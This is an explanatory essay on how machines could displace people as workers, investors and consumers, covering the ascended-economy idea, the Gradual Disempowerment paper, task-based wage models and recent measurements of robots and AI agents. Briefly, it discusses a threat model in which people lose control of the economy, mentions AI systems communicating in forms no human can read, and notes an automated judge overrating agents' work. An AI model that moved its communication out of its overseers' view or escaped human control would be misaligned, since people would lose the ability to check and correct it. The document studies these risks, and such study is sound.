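# An economy without humans: how machines could displace people as workers, investors and consumers

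## The scenario and the three roles people play in an economy

An ascended economy is a hypothetical economy that humans no longer control and that no longer serves human purposes. Factories run, banks lend and output grows, but no person does the work, directs the money or uses what is produced. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, first used the name in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a long review of *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. Many readers questioned the idea, so he discussed it again in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*.

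Hanson's book imagines a future in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. These emulated people, or "ems", can work, and anyone with spare hardware can copy them. Skilled labour becomes practically unlimited, and wages fall to the cost of running an em. Biological humans are too slow to do anything useful, but they become very rich because their savings grow with an economy that might double every month or faster. Alexander added a bleaker scenario, drawn from the philosopher Nick Land, in which growth becomes the system's only purpose. He called his version only "inspired by" Land because he thought he might be misreading him.

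### The battery company

Alexander gives the example of a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone involved has a reason for taking part that comes from outside the business. The inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a suburban mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

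Alexander then removes the people step by step. The company fires the inventor and lets a genetic algorithm (a program that varies designs and keeps the better ones) improve the batteries. Robots replace the workers, and a business-running algorithm replaces the chief executive. All of these decisions are good for profit, and Alexander thinks an ordinary company trying to maximise shareholder value might well make them. Next, an algorithm-run venture capital fund replaces the human shareholders. The mother disappears too, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials. In the last step, the whole economy works this way. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which sell to other algorithm-run companies. Such an economy, which Alexander calls "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", could still dig mines, build railways and show every sign of growth.

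In the review, Alexander added that no humans are left, because keeping them is inefficient. He dropped that sentence from the second essay, so the later version leaves open what happened to them.

The profit argument also covers only part of the scenario. A board can dismiss an inventor, a workforce and a chief executive and compare costs before and after, but nobody at the company dismisses its shareholders or customers. People lose those two roles only if savers hand their money to a fund and sales to people shrink relative to sales to other firms. Alexander did claim in the review that removing humans increases efficiency at every step. He pointed out that algorithmic trading firms were already pushing out human investors, and that most consumers were already companies, governments and other organisations.

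Whether that last claim holds depends on which purchases one counts. Much of what firms buy from each other is intermediate demand, meaning goods used up in making other goods. A battery maker that buys lithium is a customer, but it wants the lithium only because it expects someone to want the battery. Final demand is the spending at the end of such chains, which consists of household and government consumption, investment and net exports. The first reader to comment on the second essay, who signed as Graeme, had a related worry. He could imagine software replacing managers and investors, but not seven billion consumers. Even if most of those consumers lost their economic place, he expected a few million exceptionally wealthy owners of AI to remain.

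Alexander did not expect this scenario to happen and thought it "nowhere near weird enough" to be the real future. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that superintelligence is probably too unstable and would "explode" in the laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He thought something like the ascended economy would follow under Hanson's assumptions (human-level AI is hard to build, no intelligence explosion comes soon, the economy grows fast) if one removed the human-like ems from the workforce. His prediction therefore depends mostly on timing, though earlier in the essay he also doubted that human stockholders of last resort could vanish, or that a self-sufficient loop of firms such as a steel maker and a maker of mining robots could form, except by accident. If capable AI arrives gradually and spreads through ordinary businesses, his argument about timing fails, but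 his doubts about owners and customers remain.

### The circular flow of income

Economists describe an ordinary economy, where people fill every role, as a circular flow. Households supply firms with labour and capital. Firms pay them wages for the labour, and profits, interest and rent for the capital. Households spend part of this income on goods and services (consumption) and save the rest. Banks and financial markets pass the savings on to firms that want new machines and buildings (investment). Both kinds of spending return to firms as sales, which pay for the next round of wages and profits. Governments tax and spend within this loop, and foreign trade adds flows in and out.

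Every purchase is somebody's income, so one can measure the size of the economy by spending or by income. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on final output, while gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earned by producing it. The totals are equal in principle but only roughly match in the data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which keeps the US national accounts, publishes both measures and their average. For the second quarter of 2026, it estimated real growth at an annual rate of 1.5% by spending and 2.2% by income.

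Suppose an economy has no government, no foreign trade and a total income of 100. Firms pay out 60 in wages and 40 in profits. Households spend 70 on consumption and save 30, which firms borrow to buy machines. Income (60 + 40) equals spending (70 + 30). If robots then take over all the work, wages fall to 0 and profits rise to 100. Income still equals spending, provided that whoever receives the 100 spends or invests all of it. The loss of wages therefore does not by itself break the loop of income and spending, but it changes who receives the income and so who decides what it is spent on.

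The proportions in the example are the round US figures that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use in *Gradual Disempowerment* to describe the present economy. They put the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, at about 60%, and consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. From this they conclude that the economy is primarily a system in which humans produce things for other humans. Their example is a cup of coffee, which customers can reliably buy because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going. Customers have money to spend mainly because they also do useful work. The economy serves coffee drinkers because it depends on their labour and spending, and nobody had to design it to do so.

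The consumption figure is about right. Consumer spending was 67.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024), and its annual rate was $22.3 trillion by the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). But the share has varied widely. The annual series in the Bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) starts at 74% in 1929, rises to 81.8% in 1932 and falls to about 53% in 1942, when the United States was at war and its government was buying much of the output. Machines had not displaced consumers, and the military goods served a human purpose even though households didn't buy them. A low consumer share is therefore weak evidence that an economy no longer serves people.

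Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share remarkably stable for over a century, but recent US data show a decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, as Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026) notes. This series covers only nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% figure. A broader measure has also fallen. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. It lists several causes proposed by economists, including cheaper computing, globalisation, dominant "superstar"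 firms and weaker unions, so the fall is not a measure of AI's effect.

American households buy about two thirds of what the country produces, while pay makes up about half of its income. Households cover the difference from other sources such as dividends, pensions and government benefits. Many Americans already depend on investment income for part of their consumption.

### Taking the roles apart

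In his review, Alexander wrote that the economic system needs humans "only as laborers, investors, and consumers". The list is useful, but investment and consumption each include several activities that a machine could take over separately.

| Role | Part | What a person does today | What "no humans" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Working | Makes goods, provides services, manages others | Software and robots do all the paid work |
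| Investment | Saving | Leaves some income unspent | Firms and funds build up capital from their own earnings |
| Investment | Allocating | Decides which firms and projects get money | Algorithms decide |
| Investment | Owning | Holds the claim to assets and profits | No chain of ownership ends in a person |
| Consumption | Choosing | Picks what to buy | Software picks |
| Consumption | Paying | Supplies the money | The money belongs to a firm or a machine |
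| Consumption | Benefiting | Uses or enjoys the result | Nothing that the economy makes ends up serving a person |

Labour seems simple because it has only one part. Artificial labour means software or robots that do work a person would otherwise do, and that someone can build, own and multiply like capital. If it takes every job, people no longer take part in the economy as workers, though they may still do very well as investors and consumers. Hanson's rich humans are the clearest example, since they contribute no useful work and their capital keeps growing. But the workers in his book, called ems, are copies of human minds, so it is unclear whether they count as people. Alexander feared that employers would edit the ems, suppressing sexual desire and wandering attention, until almost no interesting difference remained between them and machines. Hanson disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander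 on Age of Em*. He argued that breaks and wandering minds help people work well, so competition would preserve much of what Alexander expected it to remove. He also saw no reason to deny value to minds absorbed in their work. His reply disputed what such a world would be worth, but it did not dispute that people could lose the three roles.

The parts of the investor's role are easy to separate. Alexander imagines a robo-investor that takes your money and, a couple of years later, returns what is hopefully a larger sum, with no human involved in between. Software then handles all the capital allocation, deciding which firms, projects and assets receive money, but the saver and the owner are still people. Conversely, a human fund manager may go on choosing shares for a pool of capital that ultimately belongs to no one in particular.

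Consumption involves choosing, paying and benefiting, and different people can do each, even within a family. A mother chooses and pays for the car that takes her child to soccer practice. When a state pays for someone's medicine, a doctor chooses it, taxpayers fund it and the patient benefits. A buying agent, meaning software that selects or pays for goods, adds another party. If it orders groceries with money from a person's bank account and the person eats them, the software has taken over only the choosing. If a firm's software buys electricity for a data centre with the firm's money, no person chooses or directly pays, and whether a person benefits depends on what the data centre is for.

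Once the parts are separated, the later steps in the story of the battery company appear to displace people less completely than the early ones. The robots remove human labour from the factory. When the algorithmic fund buys the shares, people no longer decide where the capital goes, but they lose ownership only if nobody owns the fund. When trucks replace the mother as the buyer, the batteries no longer reach a household directly, but a household may still benefit if the trucks carry steel for its kitchen. The human beneficiary disappears only in Alexander's final step, when every firm has made the same change. Assessing a claim that people are leaving the economy therefore means asking who does the work, who allocates the capital, who owns it and who benefits.

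### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How much losing these roles would hurt people depends on how much wealth they keep. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but progressively lose their share of economic influence. Labour's share of GDP tends toward zero, while capital ownership, government redistribution or a basic income keeps households comfortable. The economy thrives by the usual measures, and its growth may hide the shift. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

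Alexander's review had already described the milder outcome, in which people live in enclaves within the ascended economy, supported by the proceeds of their investments. He judged this "much better than we have any right to expect". Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential if people can no longer direct resources toward ends they have chosen, even if nobody's standard of living falls. Economic statistics can't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

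The first outcome could also turn into the second. In the paper's main route, machine-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if total income grows tenfold while people's income only doubles, their share falls from all of it to a fifth. If every buyer spends the same fraction of income on land, and the amount of land is fixed, then land divides in proportion to income and people end up with a fifth of it. They can buy twice as much of anything that machines can make more of, but they have much less living space. Food and housing need land and energy, so a falling share can hurt even when incomes rise. Entertainment might become almost free. The paper's second route is neglect, where firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers pay better.

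Kulveit and colleagues also include in the absolute category a state in which people can no longer understand or take part in economic decisions, which they compare to the life of cattle on an industrial farm. This state fits the category awkwardly, since farmers feed their cattle. Whether people's basic needs are met is a clearer dividing line, and loss of control is a separate harm that can occur on either side of it.

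*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that machines could displace people simply by becoming the more competitive choice in one task after another, as firms under competitive pressure adopt them. When a manager buys cheaper machine labour, a household loses a wage and, unless redistribution on an unprecedented scale makes up for it, its influence as a customer as well. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system, or several acting together, that turns against its makers. In this scenario no system has to seek power, and every one could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The paper therefore argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions, however well it works, would not be sufficient to prevent the outcome.

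## How machines replace human work, and what sets the remaining wage

Machines seldom replace a whole job at once. A doctor talks to patients, fills out insurance forms and makes phone calls, and software may handle the forms years before anyone trusts it with a diagnosis. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine can do each one more cheaply. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed much of the modern version of this task model. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can perform every task a human can.

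### From tasks to wages

A firm automates a task when a machine does it for less than a worker. If a worker earns $30 for a task, the firm will replace her with a machine that does it for $12, but not with one that does it for $35, however capable that machine is. Higher wages therefore encourage firms to automate sooner.

Suppose a product requires ten such tasks and people do all of them, at a cost of $300 per unit. Machines then become able to do four of the tasks for $12 each, and the cost falls to $228. The direct effect is to displace workers, since a unit now takes six hours of human work instead of ten. The share of the cost that goes to wages falls from 100% to 79%. If sales stay the same, four in ten workers have to look for other work, which pushes wages down.

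The productivity gain works against this displacement. Production has become 24% cheaper, and if competition forces the firm to pass the savings on, customers can buy more of the product or spend the money elsewhere, both of which raise demand for the tasks that people still do. But sales of this product would have to grow by two thirds to keep all its workers busy. The gain is smaller when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. At $29 a task, the machine displaces just as many people but lowers the product's cost by little more than 1%.

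New tasks can restore some of the lost work. If the firm starts selling custom versions that need two extra hours of human labour, each unit costs $288, and wages make up 83% of that cost. New tasks raise both demand for workers and the labour share, whereas a productivity gain can raise wages while the labour share keeps falling.

Past automation came with many new jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that six out of ten jobs people hold today didn't exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh doubt that this can continue indefinitely. They divide work into small pieces, such as reading a student's facial expression or preparing a slide, and argue that new jobs only recombine old pieces. A prompt engineer, for example, defines a goal, writes a request, reads the result and decides whether to try again, and people did all of that before chatbots existed. If machines can already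 do every piece, they can do a new job as soon as somebody invents it.

Pay for the remaining work also depends on which tasks machines take over. Imas describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on bookkeepers and warehouse workers. Accounting software took over the simpler part of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder part of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay.

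### The wage ceiling

Once a machine can do a task, the cost of using the machine limits what an employer will pay a person for the same work. Suppose a machine rents for $6 an hour, including electricity and upkeep, and a person works two thirds as fast. An hour of the person's work replaces 40 minutes of machine time, which costs $4, so an employer would rent the machine rather than pay the person more than $4 an hour. If machines are scarce and rent for $60 an hour, the limit rises to $40, even though the worker is no more skilled.

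In general, the wage ceiling equals the machine's hourly rent multiplied by the person's speed relative to the machine. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives the same rule for an economy that runs on compute, or computing capacity. Restrepo, who teaches at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, shows that people competing with AGI earn at most the value of the compute their work saves. They earn the most from whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replicate.

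The ceiling therefore depends on what happens to machine rents. In a 2026 interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. There were more and better chips by then, but smarter models had made each chip more useful. Trammell observed, however, that over the longer history of Moore's law, the value of a given amount of computation has halved about every 18 months. Korinek and Suh expect that compute could earn very high returns at first and then, after enough investment, become just another form of capital. Workers might benefit from a shortage of machines for some years, but their high wages would also give manufacturers a reason to build more machines.

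People may earn less than the $4 or $40 ceiling, because many displaced workers competing for the same task can push its wage down.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, illustrate the idea with ants. Even a being far superior to ants might gain by trading with them, because doing their work itself would take time away from other tasks.

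Suppose a machine can review 30 contracts or design 10 parts in an hour, while a person can review 20 contracts or design one part. The machine is better at both, but an hour of human contract review frees 40 minutes of machine time, while an hour of human design work frees only six. The person should therefore review contracts and leave the design to the machine. If a machine rents for $6 an hour, the person's hour is worth $4 in contract review and 60 cents in design.

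The person should take the task in which they have a comparative advantage, but the machine's rent determines how much that task can pay. If food and housing cost the equivalent of $10 for every hour worked, the person cannot live on what the job pays. A minimum wage of $10 would not help, because no employer would pay $10 for work worth $4.

The prediction that some work will remain for people assumes that employing them costs nothing beyond their wages. Patel argued that firms may come to organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms no human can read. Trammell agreed, and added that a person doing one tenth of a job could lower the quality of the rest or slow it down. If supervision and delays cost $5 an hour, a firm would lose money by employing someone who saves it $4 of machine time an hour, even if that person worked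 for free.

Restrepo also corrects a stronger version of the reply, in which machines would specialise in some essential tasks and leave others to people. David Ricardo's example of two trading countries requires only that at least one of them specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Here the stock of machines is the large country. As that stock grows, any essential task left entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy, so machines end up doing some of every essential task.

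Trammell takes a more hopeful view of wages in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He compares people to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were alone in the world because they can trade with everyone else. He expects machines to raise wages similarly under the most straightforward assumptions, though he thinks wages could also fall to zero. The comparison depends on whether people could support themselves without the machines, as Italians could without trade by using their own farms and factories. Workers who own no land, energy or tools have no such economy to fall back on, particularly if machine-run firms have already outbid them for land.

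### Jobs that still need a person

Since a job contains many tasks, machines can take over most tasks while most jobs still need a person. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) assume that a job needs a person as long as machines cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and each core task independently has probability β of being among them, then a job with τ core tasks still needs a person with probability 1 − β^τ.

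If 90% of tasks are automated, the probability that a job with ten core tasks still needs a person is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Core tasks in the job | 90% of tasks automated | 99% automated | 99.9% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |

Automating the last few tasks eliminates far more jobs than automating the early ones. Jobs made up of ten tasks look fairly safe when 90% of tasks are automated, but most of them disappear as that share rises from 90% to 99%.

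The 65% figure rests on the questionable assumption that tasks within a job are automated independently. These tasks tend to be similar, and a model that can draft a legal memo can probably also summarise the case. If all the core tasks of a job become automatable together, 90% automation leaves people in only 10% of jobs. If the remaining 10% of tasks is instead spread evenly, so that every ten-task job keeps one human task, every job still needs a person. The 65% figure falls roughly midway between these extremes and should not be read as a forecast.

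A job that still needs a person may need fewer people than before. If machines do nine tasks out of ten, and the tasks take equal time, one worker can serve ten times as many customers. Imas told Patel that employment then depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to a lower price. Sales would have to rise tenfold to keep all the workers. Such a rise seems possible for software, where people keep finding new uses, but not for food. Differences in quality can also slow the replacement of workers. Trammell cited a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a firm keeps a person on all ten tasks because the machine can do nine of them, but less well than the person.

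Edhan and Hellman also show why pay in the surviving jobs is a poor guide to how workers are doing overall. Near full automation, the loss of human tasks reduces total labour income and the number of human-filled jobs at the same rate, so it doesn't itself change the average income per job. For example, if 100 people each earn $50,000, then 99 of the jobs vanish and total labour income falls from $5 million to $50,000, the remaining job still pays $50,000, but the average across everyone who wants work is $500.

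Total labour income near that limit is proportional to the share of tasks left to people, multiplied by one factor for how much AI raises their productivity and another for the amount of capital and other inputs. It persists only if productivity and capital grow fast enough to offset the loss of tasks. Adding artificial labour can raise or lower people's income. In Edhan and Hellman's model, it lowers their income if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour (how readily firms swap one for the other as their relative cost changes) exceeds 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. With α at 0.4, the threshold is 2.5. Edhan and Hellman also examine when automation can pay for itself without workers' savings, a condition they call breakaway.

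### Wages and the labour share in the long run

Korinek and Suh assume that tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and people can do tasks of any complexity. That level rises over time, in line with trends such as Moore's law.

To see what happens to wages in their model, suppose the economy has one unit of human labour and four units of machines, a unit of either does the same amount of any task both can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. As long as people do only the tasks that machines cannot, output is 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/L), where K and L are the quantities of machines and labour and β is again the automated share of tasks. The wage is what an extra unit of labour adds to output.

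| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, machines speed up part of the work and people become the scarce input for the rest, so the wage more than doubles. Once machines can do more than 80% of tasks, the remaining tasks are too few to occupy everyone. Some people then have to work on tasks that machines can also do, where a person's work is worth exactly as much as a machine's. In this case, the wage loses all its gains while a fifth of tasks still need people.

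Investment can delay the fall in wages. With nine units of machines instead of four, the wage at 80% automation is 3.2 rather than 1.0, because the extra machines make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. At full automation, adding machines no longer raises the wage, which stays at 1.0 in this example.

Whether full automation arrives depends on how complex human tasks can get. If their complexity has an upper limit, as the finite computing power of a brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If complexity has no limit, wages can rise forever provided enough tasks are extremely complex; otherwise they eventually collapse. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, reaching AGI within 5 or 20 years makes growth about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, but wages collapse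 near the end. Scarce minerals or other inputs that nobody can reproduce worsen the outlook for wages and can stop growth.

Restrepo assumes that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, the amount of which can stay fixed without its price exploding. Energy production and logistics are plausible bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

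Fortune (2026) reported this result as meaning that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Employers leave this work to people because so many are already available that their wages are below the cost of the compute that would replace them. If wages rose above that cost, machines would take over, so these jobs are secure only while pay stays below that ceiling.

In both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, people end up earning what it would cost to replace them with a machine. Restrepo concludes that wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, while in Korinek and Suh's model they collapse. Much of the disagreement is about the starting point for comparison. In the table above, the final wage equals the wage of people working without any machines but is less than half the peak. Today's workers already work with a large stock of machines,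 and part of their pay reflects the scarcity of human work. They could lose that part even if the long-run wage were higher than some earlier baseline.

Better software doesn't necessarily lower the long-run wage in Restrepo's model. If it halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would also produce twice as much, so the wage would stay the same. A worker's wage falls if the compute needed for her task falls faster than the compute needed for other tasks.

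In Restrepo's model, wages settle at a fixed level while compute and output keep growing, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. He gives no date for this. He puts the total capacity of today's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54, which would make human work a negligible part of the total, but that would require building many more computers.

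### Paying for a person

The wage ceiling applies only if customers don't care who does the work. If a machine nurse rents for $6 an hour and patients would pay $50 an hour more for an equally good human, a hospital could pay the human up to $56 an hour. Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. A doctor's services might belong to it even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient.

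Imas expects this sector to grow as machines make other things cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now. People eat no less, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on services. He cites Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Similarly, the top fifth of American households today spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

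In an experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints and varied how many copies they said existed. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to that of AI-made ones. (In the interview with Patel, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference for AI-made prints, which is a stronger claim than the 21% in his essay.) Bidders therefore valued uniqueness more when a person had made the print, but this doesn't show what they would pay for a human nurse or accountant. Imas also notes that relational sectors such as education, care and hospitality already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that figure includes everyone in those sectors, and some customers there might gladly accept a machine.

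Trammell's essay for Forethought shows how even a weak preference for human work could keep the labour share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human service at most one. But if L stays fixed at 1 while K grows, the value of each extra machine-made good falls faster than the quantity rises, so the share of spending on human service increases from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

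He does not expect this to happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy, and advanced AI could speed up invention. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but people now also spend money on later inventions such as cars and smartphones. Even now, arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%. In the formula, new inventions raise the limit of 10, so people never get close to having enough machine-made goods.

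Time is another limit. A concert or a human-driven taxi ride takes time that a person could spend on something else, and as machine-made alternatives improve, people may decline the human version even when it is free. Spending could also go to land and other scarce goods, or to goods that people buy to beat each other, such as weapons and legal services. Trammell also told Patel that people who never tire of accumulating capital will tend to save more and end up with most of the wealth, so their tastes would count for more.

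Imas concedes that the labour share may fall, but claims that it will not go to zero and that human service will remain a substantial part of rich economies. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that its model leaves out the invention of new goods, so it cannot settle what happens to the labour share. The objection is good, but it matters less for wages than for the labour share. If the economy grew to fifty times its present size and spent only 2% of its income on human work, workers would together receive as much as the whole economy produces today. How well they lived would then depend on the price of land and other things that remain scarce.

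Societies could also reserve certain work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Trammell expects such restrictions to be temporary, because political systems that rely on more efficient AI would tend to outcompete the rest. Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is strong where the stakes are high, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch.

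Economists have little data to settle this. Imas suggests asking people what they would pay for a service that machines perform entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks. Such surveys could show which current jobs customers want people to keep. Patel pointed out, and Imas agreed, that the surveys cannot measure demand for machine-made goods that nobody has invented yet.

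## How much work machines do today

The wage models above describe where an economy could end up once machines can do every task. Measuring how far machines have come requires separating what they can do, what people use them for, and how many workers have lost their jobs to them. A law firm might buy software that can draft contracts, use it only to check its lawyers' drafts, and still employ as many lawyers as before.

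### Factory robots

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that welds, lifts, paints or assembles. The world's factories had 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 that year, up 11%. *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (Popa, 2026) puts the number at 603,000, compared with 254,000 in 2015, an average increase of about 9% a year. The number in operation grew by roughly 400,000, so around 200,000 of the new robots replaced old ones that went out of service.

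China accounted for nearly all of the growth in robot installations in 2025. Its factories installed 354,000 robots, almost 60,000 more than the year before, while the world total rose by about 60,000. Outside China, installations rose by 12% in the United States and 15% in India, but fell by 19% in Japan and 11% in the European Union.

New robots also go mainly to a few industries. In China, makers of electronics, cars, metals and machinery installed 72% of the new robots. Food and drink manufacturers there installed 37% fewer than the year before, and textile makers installed 92% fewer. In the United States, car makers installed 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

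The International Federation of Robotics forecasts that annual robot installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7% a year, somewhat slower than in the past decade, even though the federation expects AI to make robots more capable and easier to program. The federation has no obvious reason to forecast too low, since its members include robot makers and its president is also an executive at Teradyne Robotics.

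None of these figures measures how much work the robots do, because one robot may weld for three shifts a day while another stands idle between orders. Nor does every robot displace a worker. Some fill vacancies, and the federation expects labour shortages to drive part of the demand. American factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025. Employment in US manufacturing then rose by 117,000 between December 2025 and November 2026, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, though manufacturers might have hired even more people without the robots.

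### AI agents on freelance projects

Software is harder to count than robots because one program can run as thousands of copies. Researchers have instead tested what it can do, increasingly on work that people have been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own.

The test consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, which the researchers collected from 358 freelancers, The Decoder reports. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals over 6,000 hours. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost $600. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work, which human judges compare with the professional's. The automation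 rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of the 240 projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of about one project.)

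| Model | Projects at professional standard | Automation rate | Spending cap per project | Cap divided by automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what a client would pay for each acceptable result if she gave the agent every project, paid the full cap each time and threw away the failures. None of the three models is cheaper than the average freelancer, who charged $600, and the client would still have to check which results were acceptable. The estimate is probably too high, because the Center set the caps so that agents would rarely reach them, and a client could soon learn which projects agents do well. Agents could then be profitable for some kinds of work long before they could replace freelancers in general.

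The best rate rose sixfold in under a year because both the models and their tools improved. In the newer tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision, which the Center for AI Safety found especially useful. Measuring models and tools together seems right here, since a firm deciding whether to replace a freelancer would also use the best tools available. Because the sample is small, chance alone could move Fable 5's rate by four or five percentage points either way, far too little to explain the increase.

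Most of the work still falls short. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed.

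A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this, and another AI might have too. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human judges did, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Checking a 3D model means opening it in the right program and inspecting it as a client would, which agents still do poorly. For now, a firm that hands such work to an agent has to pay a person to check it, which can take up much of the saving.

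It is also hard to predict which projects an agent will complete. In coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but the Center found no such pattern in these projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at work a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

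Even a much higher score would not mean that machines could do whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants, found the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

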